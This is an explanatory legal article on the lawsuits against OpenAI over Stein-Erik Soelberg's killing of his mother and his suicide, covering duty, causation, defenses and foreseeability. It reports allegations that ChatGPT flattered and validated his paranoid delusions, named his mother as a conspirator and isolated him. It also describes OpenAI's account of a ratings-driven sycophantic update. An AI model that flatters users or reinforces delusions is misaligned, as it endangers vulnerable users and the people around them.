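# Chatbot maker liability to people killed by users: the Soelberg case

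## The deaths of Suzanne Adams and Stein-Erik Soelberg and the two lawsuits

In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology worker, killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself at the house they shared in Old Greenwich, Connecticut. For months beforehand he had held long conversations with ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, and had posted recordings of some of them online. In two lawsuits filed in December 2025, the executor of Adams's estate is suing OpenAI over her killing, and Soelberg's estate is suing the company over his death. Adams never used ChatGPT, so her estate's claim depends on whether a chatbot's maker is liable for what a user does to someone else.

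### The killing and the years before it

Police said that Soelberg killed his mother and then himself (Fortune, 2025), and both estates accept that account. Sources differ on the date. Courthouse News' *Bank sues OpenAI over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT conversations* reports that mother and son died on 3 August and that police found the bodies two days later, after a neighbor asked for a welfare check. Edelson (2026), the law firm for Adams's estate, gives 5 August, as does Hagens Berman, the firm for Soelberg's estate, in *Lawsuit Filed Against OpenAI Following Murder-Suicide in Connecticut*. The later date is probably when the bodies were found.

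The fullest account of Soelberg's earlier life comes from Hagens Berman, the law firm arguing his estate's case. The firm says that until 2018 he was a husband, a father and a technology professional whose life was "normal, even idyllic". Then his mental health worsened. He divorced, moved in with his mother and showed signs of unsafe drinking. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the lawyers say he spent hundreds of hours with it in the months from early 2025. By the estate's own account, his troubles were several years old when those conversations began. The estate claims that he was already unwell and that ChatGPT made him much worse.

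### The posted conversations and the missing logs

The Associated Press reported in December 2025 that Soelberg had posted several hours of video on YouTube in which he scrolls through his conversations with ChatGPT. Most of what the public knows about the conversations comes from these videos. In the conversations he filmed, ChatGPT assured him that he was not mentally ill and agreed that people were conspiring against him.

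Lawyers for Adams's estate drew on these posts for their complaint, the document that opens a lawsuit and gives the plaintiff's version of events. Two of the exchanges they cite concern Adams. In one, Soelberg was disturbed by a blinking light on the printer in her home office. The estate alleges ChatGPT replied that the printer was "not just a printer" but a surveillance device, and that his mother knew it was being used against him. In the other, Soelberg wrote that Adams and a friend had tried to poison him with psychedelic drugs through his car's vents, and ChatGPT treated the supposed poisoning as part of a coordinated assassination attempt.

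Soelberg raised the poisoning story himself, and ChatGPT accepted it and added to it. In the exchange about the printer, if the estate's account is right, he expressed only unease, and ChatGPT supplied the plot and his mother's part in it. The printer allegation is more damaging to OpenAI because ChatGPT would have done more than agree with a user's mistaken belief.

The estate also alleges, according to Courthouse News, that Soelberg and ChatGPT built up a set of beliefs together over months. It says he asked ChatGPT to "decode" receipts, shipping delays and cell towers, and that ChatGPT listed more than ten attempts on his life and praised him for surviving them. ChatGPT also told him that it loved him and was his best friend, which the estate says cut him off further from friends and family.

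According to Hagens Berman, Soelberg at one point asked ChatGPT for a clinical evaluation of whether he was ill, and it produced a mock medical report that put his "Delusion Risk Score" near zero and concluded that he was right to think somebody was watching him. Lawyers for the same estate also allege that ChatGPT told him he was not crazy and that he had computer chips in his brain, in a passage of the complaint that appears in Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*.

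The videos are limited evidence because Soelberg chose what to film and had reason to choose replies that supported his beliefs. They show what ChatGPT wrote on those occasions, but they cannot support the broader allegation by Adams's estate that ChatGPT never offered him an ordinary explanation for anything, since he may not have posted sensible replies that he disliked. The Associated Press found no discussion in the public chats of Soelberg killing his mother or himself. Soelberg's estate nevertheless claims, in Courthouse News' summary, that ChatGPT encouraged him to kill his mother. Either the unpublished chats contain such encouragement, or the claim rests on the inference that telling a deluded man his mother is trying to murder him amounts to encouraging him to kill her.

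The complete logs, which OpenAI holds, would do much to settle the point. Adams's estate says the company declined to hand over the full history, according to the Associated Press. Adams had no part in the account, and the bank acting as her executor cannot simply log in to it. When the estate filed its suit, its lawyer Jay Edelson said that the logs "promise to document that pattern in detail", but the estate had not received them in full. Soelberg's estate says its attorneys have reviewed chatbot responses, though it is unclear from Hagens Berman's announcement whether these came from the videos or from the account itself. It is also unclear whether OpenAI has since given the complete logs to either estate.

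### The Adams suit

First County Bank, the executor of Adams's estate, filed its complaint in San Francisco Superior Court, a California state court, on 11 December 2025. The bank is suing several OpenAI companies, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, its business partner Microsoft, and unnamed OpenAI employees and investors. California lets plaintiffs sue people under placeholder names and identify them later. Edelson also used placeholders in the suit for the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT. The caption of their *First Amended Complaint* lists ten "John Doe" employees and ten "John Doe" investors.

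The bank's case centers on GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024 and Soelberg allegedly used. The bank says OpenAI designed a defective product that validated a user's paranoid delusions about his mother. It alleges that the company stopped requiring the model to reject users' false premises and instructed it to keep conversations going when they turned dangerous. The bank is also suing Altman, alleging that he hurried GPT-4o to market over his safety team's objections. According to the Associated Press, the bank alleges that Microsoft approved the release knowing that OpenAI had cut the testing short.

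Edelson describes the case as the first wrongful death suit to tie a chatbot to a homicide, and the first against a chatbot maker to name Microsoft. In April 2026 the firm also filed seven suits against OpenAI over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

The bank wants a jury trial and punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant and are added to any compensation. According to the Associated Press, it also wants a court order requiring OpenAI to install safeguards in ChatGPT. OpenAI's first public response neither accepted nor contested the allegations. A spokesperson called the deaths "an incredibly heartbreaking situation" and said the company would review the filings and was continuing to work with mental health clinicians to train ChatGPT to recognize distress and calm conversations down. OpenAI had launched a new version of ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, within days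 of the deaths. Courthouse News links that launch to new parental controls and a new group to study mental health and chatbots.

### What the estates have to prove

Both estates bring the same claims: strict liability for a design defect and for failure to warn, negligence on the same two grounds, violation of California's Unfair Competition Law, wrongful death, and a survival action. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Plaintiffs use it mainly to obtain court orders and get money back, and it does not provide damages for a death. The arguments over OpenAI's liability mostly concern elements of the other claims.

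Negligence is carelessness that the law makes a person pay for. A plaintiff has to prove four things:

1. The defendant owed a duty of care, meaning a legal obligation to take reasonable care towards the person harmed.
2. The defendant breached that duty by doing less than a reasonable person or company would have done.
3. The breach caused the harm.
4. The harm is of a kind for which the law awards compensation.

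The claim fails if any one of them is missing. OpenAI could have designed GPT-4o carelessly and still owe Adams's estate nothing, if it had no legal duty towards her or a jury found that its carelessness did not cause her death.

Under strict product liability, a plaintiff must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. The maker is then liable even if it took every reasonable precaution. A design defect is a flaw in the whole product line rather than in a single unit. A product can also be defective because it lacks an adequate warning, but in California the maker is liable for this only if it knew of the risk or could have known of it from the science of the time. Strict liability applies to products, while someone harmed by a service normally has to prove negligence. This is one reason plaintiffs plead both theories.

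Wrongful death and survival claims differ in whose loss the court compensates. A wrongful death claim belongs to the surviving relatives and compensates them for losing the person's support, company and care. A survival action is the claim the dead person could have brought if she had lived, and it passes to her estate. In California, an executor can bring both, the first on behalf of the relatives and the second for the estate. For either claim, the plaintiff still has to establish negligence, product liability or some other wrong that caused the death.

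### The Soelberg estate suit

Emily Lyons, the administrator of Soelberg's estate, sued on 29 December 2025 in the federal court in San Francisco. The defendants are the OpenAI Foundation, which governs the company, its subsidiaries, and executives including Altman. Lyons is seeking survival damages, compensation for economic losses, punitive damages and changes to the chatbot's design, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

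Her lawyers put much of the blame on the combination of two features. One is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with and flatter its user even when the user is wrong. The other is ChatGPT's memory, which carried Soelberg's earlier statements into later conversations, so each exchange could build on the delusions in the last. The lawyers also fault OpenAI for failing to detect patterns consistent with paranoid psychosis, for human-like design that encouraged emotional attachment, and for not automatically ending conversations that put an identified third party at risk. That last complaint concerns people like Adams, although the suit is on behalf of Soelberg's estate.

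The two cases can be hard to tell apart in news coverage. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* names Lyons as the representative of Soelberg's estate, but the word "family" in the headline could describe either estate. Lyons's complaint also attributes both deaths to ChatGPT and tells much the same story as the bank's, based on the same conversations. But the plaintiffs are different, any money would go to different estates, and a ruling in one case is not a ruling in the other.

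| | Adams suit | Soelberg estate suit |
|---|---|---|
| Case | *First County Bank v. OpenAI*, CGC-25-631477 | *Lyons v. OpenAI Foundation*, 3:25-cv-11037 |
| Plaintiff | First County Bank, executor for Suzanne Adams | Emily Lyons, administrator for Stein-Erik Soelberg |
| Central harm | Soelberg's killing of Adams | Soelberg's suicide |
| Court | San Francisco Superior Court (state) | Northern District of California (federal) |
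| Filed | 11 December 2025 | 29 December 2025 |
| Defendants | OpenAI companies, Altman, Microsoft, unnamed employees and investors | OpenAI companies and executives, including Altman |
| Plaintiff's lawyers | Edelson | Hagens Berman |

### How far the cases have got

In November 2025, before the bank filed the Adams suit, lawyers for seven other plaintiffs asked the California courts to coordinate eight suits against OpenAI. Coordination puts cases from different counties before one judge, who handles the shared legal questions and the exchange of evidence. Each case keeps its own plaintiff and facts. The lawyers argued that the suits involved the same defendants and the same version of the same product, that OpenAI would raise the same defenses in each, and that separate judges might contradict one another in an area of law with very few appellate decisions. The court received notice on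 2 January 2026 that the Adams suit might be added to the eight.

OpenAI and Altman supported coordination. First County Bank and Adam Raine's father, both clients of Edelson, opposed it. Judge Stephen Murphy did not record their reasons in his order, but Adams did not fit the petition's description of "consumers injured or killed through use" of ChatGPT, because she was not a consumer of it.

Murphy heard the parties on 30 January and granted the petition on 3 February. His decision, the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026), covers twelve suits, including the bank's. An early report, Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026), lists thirteen, probably because it includes a suit that Murphy left out for lack of proper notice. The cases are now titled *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, JCCP No. 5431. They all allege, in the words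 of plaintiffs' counsel in Tech Justice Law Project's *Case Update*, that "GPT-4o is a defective product".

The immediate effect for the bank was delay, because Murphy stayed (froze) all twelve cases until a coordination trial judge took over. During the stay, nobody could challenge the pleadings or file a motion to force the disclosure of evidence, such as the chat logs. Where the exchange of evidence had already begun, the two sides still had to negotiate in good faith over what was outstanding.

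A pleading challenge is a defendant's first chance to end a case. In a California court the defendant files a demurrer, and in a federal court a motion to dismiss. The judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides only whether the law would then provide a remedy. So a judge ruling on a demurrer in the Adams suit would not decide whether ChatGPT called the printer a surveillance device, or whether the reply had anything to do with the killing. If the suit survives, the plaintiff can go on to gather evidence but has not yet proved anything. Otherwise, the whole case may end before the plaintiff sees any logs.

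In March 2026 OpenAI asked the court to dismiss or pause the Soelberg estate's suit, arguing that the Adams suit already covered the same issues. The estate replied that the two suits were distinct. Law360's *Emily Lyons v. OpenAi Foundation et al* lists the motion under 11 March and the reply under 25 March. OpenAI relied on the *Colorado River* doctrine, named after a 1976 Supreme Court decision, under which a federal court may defer to a parallel state case in exceptional circumstances. Chief District Judge Richard Seeborg denied the request on 13 April. He found "substantial doubt" that the outcome of the Adams suit would resolve the estate's claims, since the risk to Adams and the risk to Soelberg were not necessarily the same. He also criticized OpenAI's lawyers for "repeatedly" misstating the law.

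Seeborg decided only that his court would not wait for the state court. He did not rule on whether OpenAI owed anybody a duty or whether ChatGPT is a product, though some headlines made the decision sound like a victory on liability. As a result, two judges now have the same conversations and nearly the same California claims before them, and neither has to follow the other's reading of the law.

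Lawyers told the state court on 24 July 2026 that the coordinated proceeding could soon grow from about two dozen suits to fifty or more, according to Swift (2026) in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*. Swift expected the litigation to last for years. By 1 December the proceeding had grown to 33 suits before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, published the same day, reports that the families are still waiting for an answer to the basic question of whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, so strict product liability would not apply, but The San Francisco Focal reported that this was also still in dispute.

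Murphy's stay expired by its own terms once a coordination trial judge was in place. It is not clear from the press coverage whether Schulman has ruled on a challenge to the bank's complaint or set a trial date, or whether the parties have discussed a settlement. Edelson still listed Microsoft as a defendant in the Adams suit in late May 2026, and Swift was still writing about claims against the company in July.

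## How the claim for Adams differs from a claim over a user's suicide

### Why danger to others may be a separate defect

When OpenAI asked Judge Seeborg to dismiss or pause the Soelberg estate's suit, he had to consider how far a ruling on Suzanne Adams's death would settle the claims over her son's. In his order of 13 April 2026, he gave two examples of why it might not settle them. Both matter when using law or evidence from a suicide case in a case about a killing.

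Seeborg's first example was the design of GPT-4o. Both estates say that the model encouraged delusions and paranoia when it should have guarded against them. Adams's estate must also show that the model encouraged harm to a third party and so caused her death, while Soelberg's estate must show that it encouraged self-harm and so caused his suicide. Courthouse News quotes Seeborg as writing that the two questions were "not necessarily coextensive". A jury could decide that GPT-4o handled talk of suicide badly but handled a user's suspicions about a relative acceptably, or the reverse.

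The other example was the failure-to-warn claim, which depends on what the maker knew or should have known. Seeborg observed that Soelberg's violence towards himself and his violence towards Adams may be separate risks. If OpenAI's files showed that its staff worried about suicidal users, that would be strong evidence for the family of a user who killed himself. It would help Adams's estate less, unless the staff had also worried about deluded users attacking other people.

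The allegations in *Raine v. OpenAI*, the suit over the death of 16-year-old Adam Raine, give the point about design some factual support. According to the *First Amended Complaint*, ChatGPT at first refused to discuss self-harm. On 8 May 2024, OpenAI allegedly replaced the refusal with an instruction to "provide a space for users to feel heard and understood". In February 2025, his parents say, it removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content. All these rules concern users who bring up suicide or self-harm, and Soelberg's unease about a printer would not have triggered even the strictest of them. A jury could therefore find that OpenAI was careless in relaxing the rules but that the change did not contribute to Adams's death. To connect OpenAI's design changes to her death, her estate needs its other allegation, that OpenAI stopped requiring the model to reject false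 premises.

Seeborg denied a motion to dismiss without finding any defect in GPT-4o or ruling on whether the estate's complaint stated a valid claim. Hagens Berman's case page accurately lists the ruling as a denial of that motion, but readers could easily mistake it for a ruling on the claim's validity. Seeborg rejected OpenAI's complaints about forum shopping and double recovery, as The Answer San Diego reported, and noted that federal courts often hear negligence and product liability questions about new technology. None of this bears on whether OpenAI is liable. The case page now names William Orrick as the assigned judge, so Seeborg may not be the one to build on his remarks.

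The order leaves both sides with awkward incentives. OpenAI told Seeborg that the two suits were largely the same, but in the Adams suit it would do better to argue that knowing about a risk of suicide is different from knowing about a risk to bystanders. Adams's estate would benefit from the opposite view, that every document about vulnerable users counts as notice of the danger to her.

### *Raine* and OpenAI's answer

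*Raine* is the most useful comparison because it involves the same model, the same seven claims and the same plaintiff's law firm, and because OpenAI has filed an answer to the complaint, setting out its defenses.

Adam Raine began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and died in April 2025. His parents allege that he told it about his anxiety and then about his thoughts of suicide, and that by the end he was having more than 300 chats a day. They say ChatGPT gave him information about methods, urged him to hide his plans from his family and offered to draft a suicide note. If they are right, he told ChatGPT explicitly and repeatedly that he was considering suicide, and it kept the conversation going.

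OpenAI filed its answer on 25 November 2025 and denied that ChatGPT caused Raine's death. It blamed his "misuse" and "improper use" of the chatbot, according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's 'misuse' of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide*. It also relied on its terms of use, which require users to follow policies against using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm. Gizmodo reports that OpenAI says he also broke rules requiring a parent's permission and prohibiting users from getting around the safety measures. The company also cited a limitation of liability. Stocktwits' *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit* reports that under this clause, people use ChatGPT "at your sole risk" and agree not to treat its output as their only source of truth.

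In the rest of its answer, OpenAI says Raine had shown serious risk factors, including recurring suicidal thoughts, for several years before he used ChatGPT (Claims Journal, 2025). It says ChatGPT directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. It also says he told ChatGPT that he had asked people around him for help and they had ignored him. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, replied that OpenAI was blaming Raine for "engaging with ChatGPT in the very way it was programmed to act".

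OpenAI could answer in this detail because it had the chats. It says in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the parents' original complaint used selective portions of the chats, and that OpenAI gave the court the transcripts under seal. By mid-December the family had chosen to keep only some of them sealed. Each side in *Raine* can therefore check the other's quotations against the transcripts, whereas Adams's estate began its case with little more than the videos Soelberg had posted.

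### The same defenses against Adams

In the coordination petition attached to the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), lawyers predicted that OpenAI would raise the same defenses in eight suits, all of them about users. The Adams suit differs because most of the defenses in *Raine* depend on something the user did, and Adams did none of those things.

The clearest difference is in the terms of use, which bind only people who agree to them. Adams never opened an account, so she did not accept the risk of using ChatGPT, promise to follow its policies or give up any right to sue. The terms have limits even against users. The California Supreme Court held in *Vandermark v. Ford Motor Co.* (1964) that a seller could not use a contractual disclaimer to escape strict liability for an injury. California also lets minors, or their heirs if they die, cancel most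 contracts they made, which weakens the terms against Raine but not against Soelberg, who was an adult.

OpenAI might still offer the terms as evidence in the Adams suit, to show that it told Soelberg not to rely on ChatGPT as his sole source of truth. That would carry some risk, because the warning also shows that OpenAI knew the output could be false. Adams's estate could ask what OpenAI expected to happen when a deluded user ignored the warning.

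Misuse is still a possible defense, because it depends on how someone used the product, and that person need not be the one who was hurt. A carmaker can point to a reckless driver even when the injured person was a pedestrian. But the defense is narrow. California's standard jury instruction requires misuse so extraordinary that the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it and the jury should treat it as the sole cause of the harm. Nothing in Soelberg's posted conversations looks like that. He told a general-purpose chatbot about his fears and asked what it made of them, as many people do. OpenAI's policies also forbid using its services to harm others, but the public chats contain no request for help in hurting Adams. The killing itself was not a use of ChatGPT, so OpenAI would do better to present it as an intervening criminal act.

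In *Raine*, OpenAI is arguing that the person who died was already at risk of suicide. Adams had no condition that contributed to her death, but her son did. OpenAI can argue that his illness, which began years before the conversations, would have led to violence with or without ChatGPT. That causation argument could succeed, but it gives a jury no reason to blame Adams.

To rely on directions to seek help, OpenAI would first have to show that Soelberg received them. Hagens Berman alleges that ChatGPT failed to recognize his symptoms and did not encourage him to get professional help, although it took such steps on other topics. If the complete logs show dozens of suggestions that he see a doctor, OpenAI could argue that its design was reasonable and that he ignored good advice. But Adams could not heed advice given to her son, and a user convinced that his mother is plotting against him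 is unlikely to show it to her.

The argument that other people failed to step in is even weaker against Adams. She lived with her son, and OpenAI might say that she knew he was unwell. But to blame her for her own death, it would need evidence that she knew he had become dangerous to her and unreasonably did nothing. The Soelberg estate's complaint instead alleges that she and other relatives "remained unaware of the danger until it was too late".

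OpenAI has already defended itself in another case about violence towards others. A woman sued it in federal court in Florida over the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the attack. OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Those arguments concern OpenAI's own knowledge and obligations, so the victim's innocence does not rebut them. They are probably a better guide to its defense against Adams's estate than its answer in *Raine*.

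### What California's suicide cases decide

Two older California decisions stand in the way of claims over suicide, and neither fits Adams well.

*Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988) concerned Kenneth Nally, a 24-year-old who killed himself after pastors at his church had counseled him. The pastors knew he had recently attempted suicide, and his parents argued that they should have referred him to a psychiatrist. The California Supreme Court held that counselors who are not professional therapists have no general duty to make such referrals, even when they can foresee a suicide. Earlier decisions had recognized a duty to take steps to prevent suicide in special relationships, such as that of a hospital or psychiatrist with a patient, but the court declined to extend that duty to the pastors.

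OpenAI can argue that ChatGPT is even less like a psychiatrist than a pastor is. The Raines have a good reply. Nally's parents mainly complained that the pastors failed to give help, whereas the Raines allege that ChatGPT actively made things worse. The court was also reluctant to discourage religious and unpaid counseling, a concern that hardly applies to a company selling subscriptions. *Nally* therefore helps OpenAI most against the allegation that it should have intervened and least against the allegation that it designed a harmful product.

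*Nally* is not directly on point for Adams, since nobody claims that OpenAI should have stopped her from harming herself. But the court held that foreseeing a danger is not enough to create a special relationship, and OpenAI can argue against her estate that the same is true when the danger is to a third person.

In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a family sued after a man killed himself, allegedly because the defendants had threatened and humiliated him on purpose. The Court of Appeal treated causation differently for intentional and negligent wrongs. A defendant who meant to cause serious mental distress can be liable if that conduct was a substantial factor in the suicide. A merely negligent defendant may be liable if the negligence caused an uncontrollable impulse or left the person unable to realize what he was doing, but the suicide breaks the causal chain if he still understood what suicide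 was and had the power to refrain.

These suits can proceed without proof that OpenAI wanted to distress its users, so the negligence rule is most likely to matter. That rule is difficult for the Raines if the chats show that a teenager planned his death and understood it. Soelberg's estate may find the rule easier to meet because it alleges psychosis, but it must also connect the psychosis to ChatGPT, and he was ill before he used it. It is less clear how the rule would apply to strict product liability, because *Tate* came three years before the California Supreme Court adopted strict liability in *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963).

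OpenAI has no defense under *Tate* based on Adams's state of mind, because she did not choose to die. Unlike her claim, the suicide claims are supported by a criminal statute. The coordination petition cites section 401(a) of California's Penal Code, which makes it a felony to deliberately aid, advise or encourage a suicide but does not cover encouraging someone to kill another person. The law on accomplices and solicitation does cover that, but it requires an intention that would be very hard to attribute to OpenAI.

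### What is harder for Adams's estate

Adams's innocence removes the defenses that depend on her conduct, but two of the facts that make her blameless also distance her from OpenAI.

Adams had no relationship with OpenAI. The company gave Raine and Soelberg a service, held their messages and could shape every reply they received, but it had no account for Adams and no way to speak to her. Her estate's negligence claim therefore depends on showing that OpenAI owed a duty of care to someone who never used the product. Ayanian (2026), in *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*, discusses *Raine* and the Soelberg estate suit together and expects the negligence claims to depend mainly on causation. That seems reasonable for claims over users' deaths, but for a bystander, duty is likely to be as large an obstacle as causation.

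The other difficulty is that Soelberg killed his mother deliberately, and courts are often reluctant to hold one party liable for another's crime unless that kind of crime was foreseeable. Suicide is also a deliberate act, but *Tate* gives a suicide plaintiff a specific way to overcome that obstacle. Adams's estate has to rely on the general law of intervening crimes.

The warning signs differ too. Raine's parents say his chats were about suicide, and they can quote his own words. Soelberg's public chats were about surveillance and poisoning, and the Associated Press found no talk in them of killing his mother. A reader might well have worried about her, since Soelberg believed she was part of a plot to kill him, but her estate has to infer the danger from his beliefs. An explicit threat in the unpublished logs would bring the estate's evidence closer to the Raines' than anything else it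 could obtain.

### A killer's estate as plaintiff

The Soelberg estate suit combines features of the other two. The person who died was a user, so the terms of use, his prior illness and any advice he received all count against him, as they may against Raine. Hagens Berman itself says he showed signs of "suicidal actions" after his mental health declined in 2018. OpenAI can compare those signs with the risk factors it cites in *Raine*.

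But much of the suit is about danger to someone else. In a passage quoted by the Daily Journal, the estate claims that a reasonable consumer would not expect a chatbot to "put identified individuals" at risk of violence. That allegation fits Adams's death better than Soelberg's, so the estate will have to explain how a defect that endangered his mother also led him to kill himself. This is close to the question Seeborg left open. The estate's best answer is probably that both deaths came from the same delusions.

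OpenAI may also argue that a killer's estate should not profit from his crime. Section 3517 of California's Civil Code contains the old maxim that nobody can take advantage of their own wrong. Section 3333.3 prevents people from recovering damages for negligence if their own felony caused their injuries, but only if they have been convicted. Soelberg died before anyone could try him, so section 3333.3 does not appear to cover his estate.

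Courts elsewhere have been stricter. In *Cole v. Taylor* (1981), the Iowa Supreme Court rejected a suit by a woman who had murdered her former husband and blamed her psychiatrist for not preventing it. Connecticut's Supreme Court took a similar view in *Greenwald v. Van Handel* (2014), where a man accused his therapist of failing to treat his viewing of child sexual abuse images. The Connecticut decision matters more here because both deaths happened in Connecticut, and it is not settled whether that state's law or California's will govern.

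Soelberg's estate can distinguish these cases by pointing out that it is suing over his suicide, which was not a crime. It can also say that the killing and the suicide had a common cause. OpenAI would reply that he killed himself because he had just killed his mother. If the evidence supports OpenAI, the argument for barring the estate's claim becomes much stronger. It would be stronger still if the estate tried to make OpenAI cover the cost of the killing, for example any damages it might owe Adams's estate.

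Soelberg's illness would not remove his fault in a civil case. Under section 41 of California's Civil Code, people of unsound mind are liable for the wrongs they do, although they owe punitive damages only if they could tell that the act was wrong. In California, his estate could probably sue, but its damages would be heavily reduced for his share of the blame. Under Connecticut's approach, it might lose the claim altogether. These limits don't apply to Adams's estate, which is suing on behalf of the victim of the crime.

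| | *Raine* | Soelberg's estate | Adams's estate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relationship with OpenAI | User, aged 16 | User, adult | None |
| Contract | OpenAI relies on its terms; minors or their heirs can cancel most contracts | Terms may apply, but cannot disclaim strict liability | No contract |
| Fault of the deceased | OpenAI alleges misuse and rule-breaking | He killed his mother; a court may reduce or bar the claim | None alleged |
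| Intervening act | His own suicide; *Tate* applies to negligence | His own suicide, after he killed Adams; *Tate* applies to negligence | A deliberate killing by her son |
| Warning | OpenAI says ChatGPT directed him to help more than 100 times | Estate alleges ChatGPT did not direct him to professional help | No warning from OpenAI reached her |

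## What OpenAI could foresee before August 2025

OpenAI has argued in the Florida State University case that it could not have known what the gunman planned. It could say the same about Soelberg, but a company can be liable for a crime it could not have predicted in detail. How much it needed to foresee depends on whether the judge or the jury decides the question.

### The kind of harm and the particular events

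Foreseeability is one of several factors a California judge weighs when deciding whether a defendant owed a duty of care. The judge asks whether the general category of careless conduct is likely enough to lead to this kind of harm. If there is a duty, jurors decide whether, on the particular facts, the harm was foreseeable enough to make this defendant's conduct careless. They may consider foreseeability again when deciding whether that carelessness was a legal cause of the injury.

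The California Supreme Court drew this distinction in a footnote to *Ballard v. Uribe* (1986). Frank Uribe, a subcontractor, left a lift with a broken stabilizing cable in another company's fenced yard, with the keys in the lift. Percy Ballard, a worker who didn't know about the cable, fell about 35 feet from the lift. The court held that owners of heavy machinery must take care to prevent others from misusing it dangerously. A jury might have decided that Uribe was careful enough because the yard was fenced or because he told the other company about the fault, but neither fact relieved him of the duty.

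In *Cabral v. Ralphs Grocery* (2011), the same court took this approach to a truck driver who had stopped beside a freeway for a snack. Adelelmo Cabral's pickup left the road and hit the truck's trailer, killing him. The court reasoned that vehicles do sometimes leave freeways and hit things beside them, and did not ask whether the driver could have foreseen that particular collision, 16 feet from the nearest lane. It saw no good reason to exempt drivers who park there from the ordinary duty of care. The jury had put only 10 percent of the fault on the truck driver.

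A judge in the Adams suit should therefore ask about the category of conduct, not whether OpenAI could have predicted that a man in Connecticut would become suspicious of his mother's printer. The two sides can still argue over how to describe that category. Adams's estate would describe it as something like "a chatbot that confirms paranoid beliefs", and the harm as injury to a person who features in those beliefs. OpenAI would describe it as offering a general-purpose writing and research tool, which makes a killing look remote. The estate's description is closer to *Ballard*, because the footnote refers to the category of *negligent* conduct and not to the defendant's whole business.

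Jurors do not need to find that OpenAI could have foreseen the exact events. In *Bigbee v. Pacific Telephone* (1983), where a car hit a man in a telephone booth, the California Supreme Court said that only the general character of the harm has to be foreseeable. The jury would still look closely at what OpenAI knew and when, and a judge can decide the question instead if no reasonable jury could find the company careless.

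### Early warnings about chatbots

In August 2023, nine months after ChatGPT's release, the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard published an editorial in *Schizophrenia Bulletin* suggesting that AI chatbots might cause delusions in people prone to psychosis. Talking to a chatbot feels like talking to a person even though the user knows it is not one, and he suggested that this contradiction could feed delusions. He imagined, for example, a user who believed that a foreign intelligence agency was spying on him through the chatbot. Østergaard had no patients to report, and he was mainly worried about delusions concerning the chatbot itself. Soelberg's delusions were about other people, and the chatbot allegedly agreed with those delusions.

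Lawyers for the other California plaintiffs cite two more papers from 2023 in their petition, which is attached to the Superior Court of California's coordination order. Khawaja and Bélisle-Pipon wrote about users who mistake a chatbot for a therapist, and De Freitas and colleagues wrote about chatbots that fail to challenge distorted or paranoid thinking. These papers help show that researchers had written about the risk of reinforcing delusions before GPT-4o existed.

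The early evidence linking chatbots to violence came from court cases. In October 2023 a London judge sentenced Jaswant Singh Chail to nine years for a plot to kill Queen Elizabeth II. Chail had been psychotic, and a chatbot on the companion app Replika had responded approvingly when he told it he was an assassin. In December 2024 two Texas families sued the chatbot company Character.AI. One family alleged that when a 17-year-old complained about limits on his screen time, the company's chatbot expressed sympathy for children who kill their parents. Neither case involved ChatGPT, but both made international news, and a reasonable company pays attention to what happens with competitors' products.

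### The release of GPT-4o

When OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, it said the model could imitate the rhythms of human speech and try to detect people's moods. *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over ‘paranoid delusions’* (Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025) reports an allegation by Adams's estate that the company squeezed months of safety testing into a single week to launch a day before Google. The Raines make a similar allegation in their *First Amended Complaint*, adding that OpenAI broke its own testing protocols and overrode recommendations to delay.

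Independent reporting gives this some support. In July 2024, more than a year before the killing, *The Washington Post* reported that OpenAI employees had felt pressured to finish a new set of safety tests in about a week to meet the launch date. An OpenAI spokesperson conceded that the launch had been stressful but denied that the company had cut corners.

The estate still has to connect the hurried tests to Adams's death. The tests in the *Post*'s report were for catastrophic dangers, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Two more months of testing would not have exposed a tendency to agree with paranoid users unless someone had tested for it. OpenAI can therefore argue that the shortened schedule made no difference. The estate's better argument may be that OpenAI was careless not to test for this tendency, regardless of the schedule.

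### The sycophantic update of April 2025

OpenAI's own account of an update to GPT-4o supports that argument. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, three months before the killing, explains why the company withdrew the update. The update reached all users on 25 April. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended and changed the model's instructions. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version.

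OpenAI wrote that the updated model had flattered users and was also "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions, or reinforcing negative emotions". It acknowledged that this could be a safety problem, citing mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behavior.

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which an automated score for each response makes similar responses more or less likely. For this update it had added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users tend to like agreement, and the company believed that the new score had weakened the one limiting sycophancy. It also said that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations could make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a general effect. Soelberg's estate blames this combination of memory and sycophancy.

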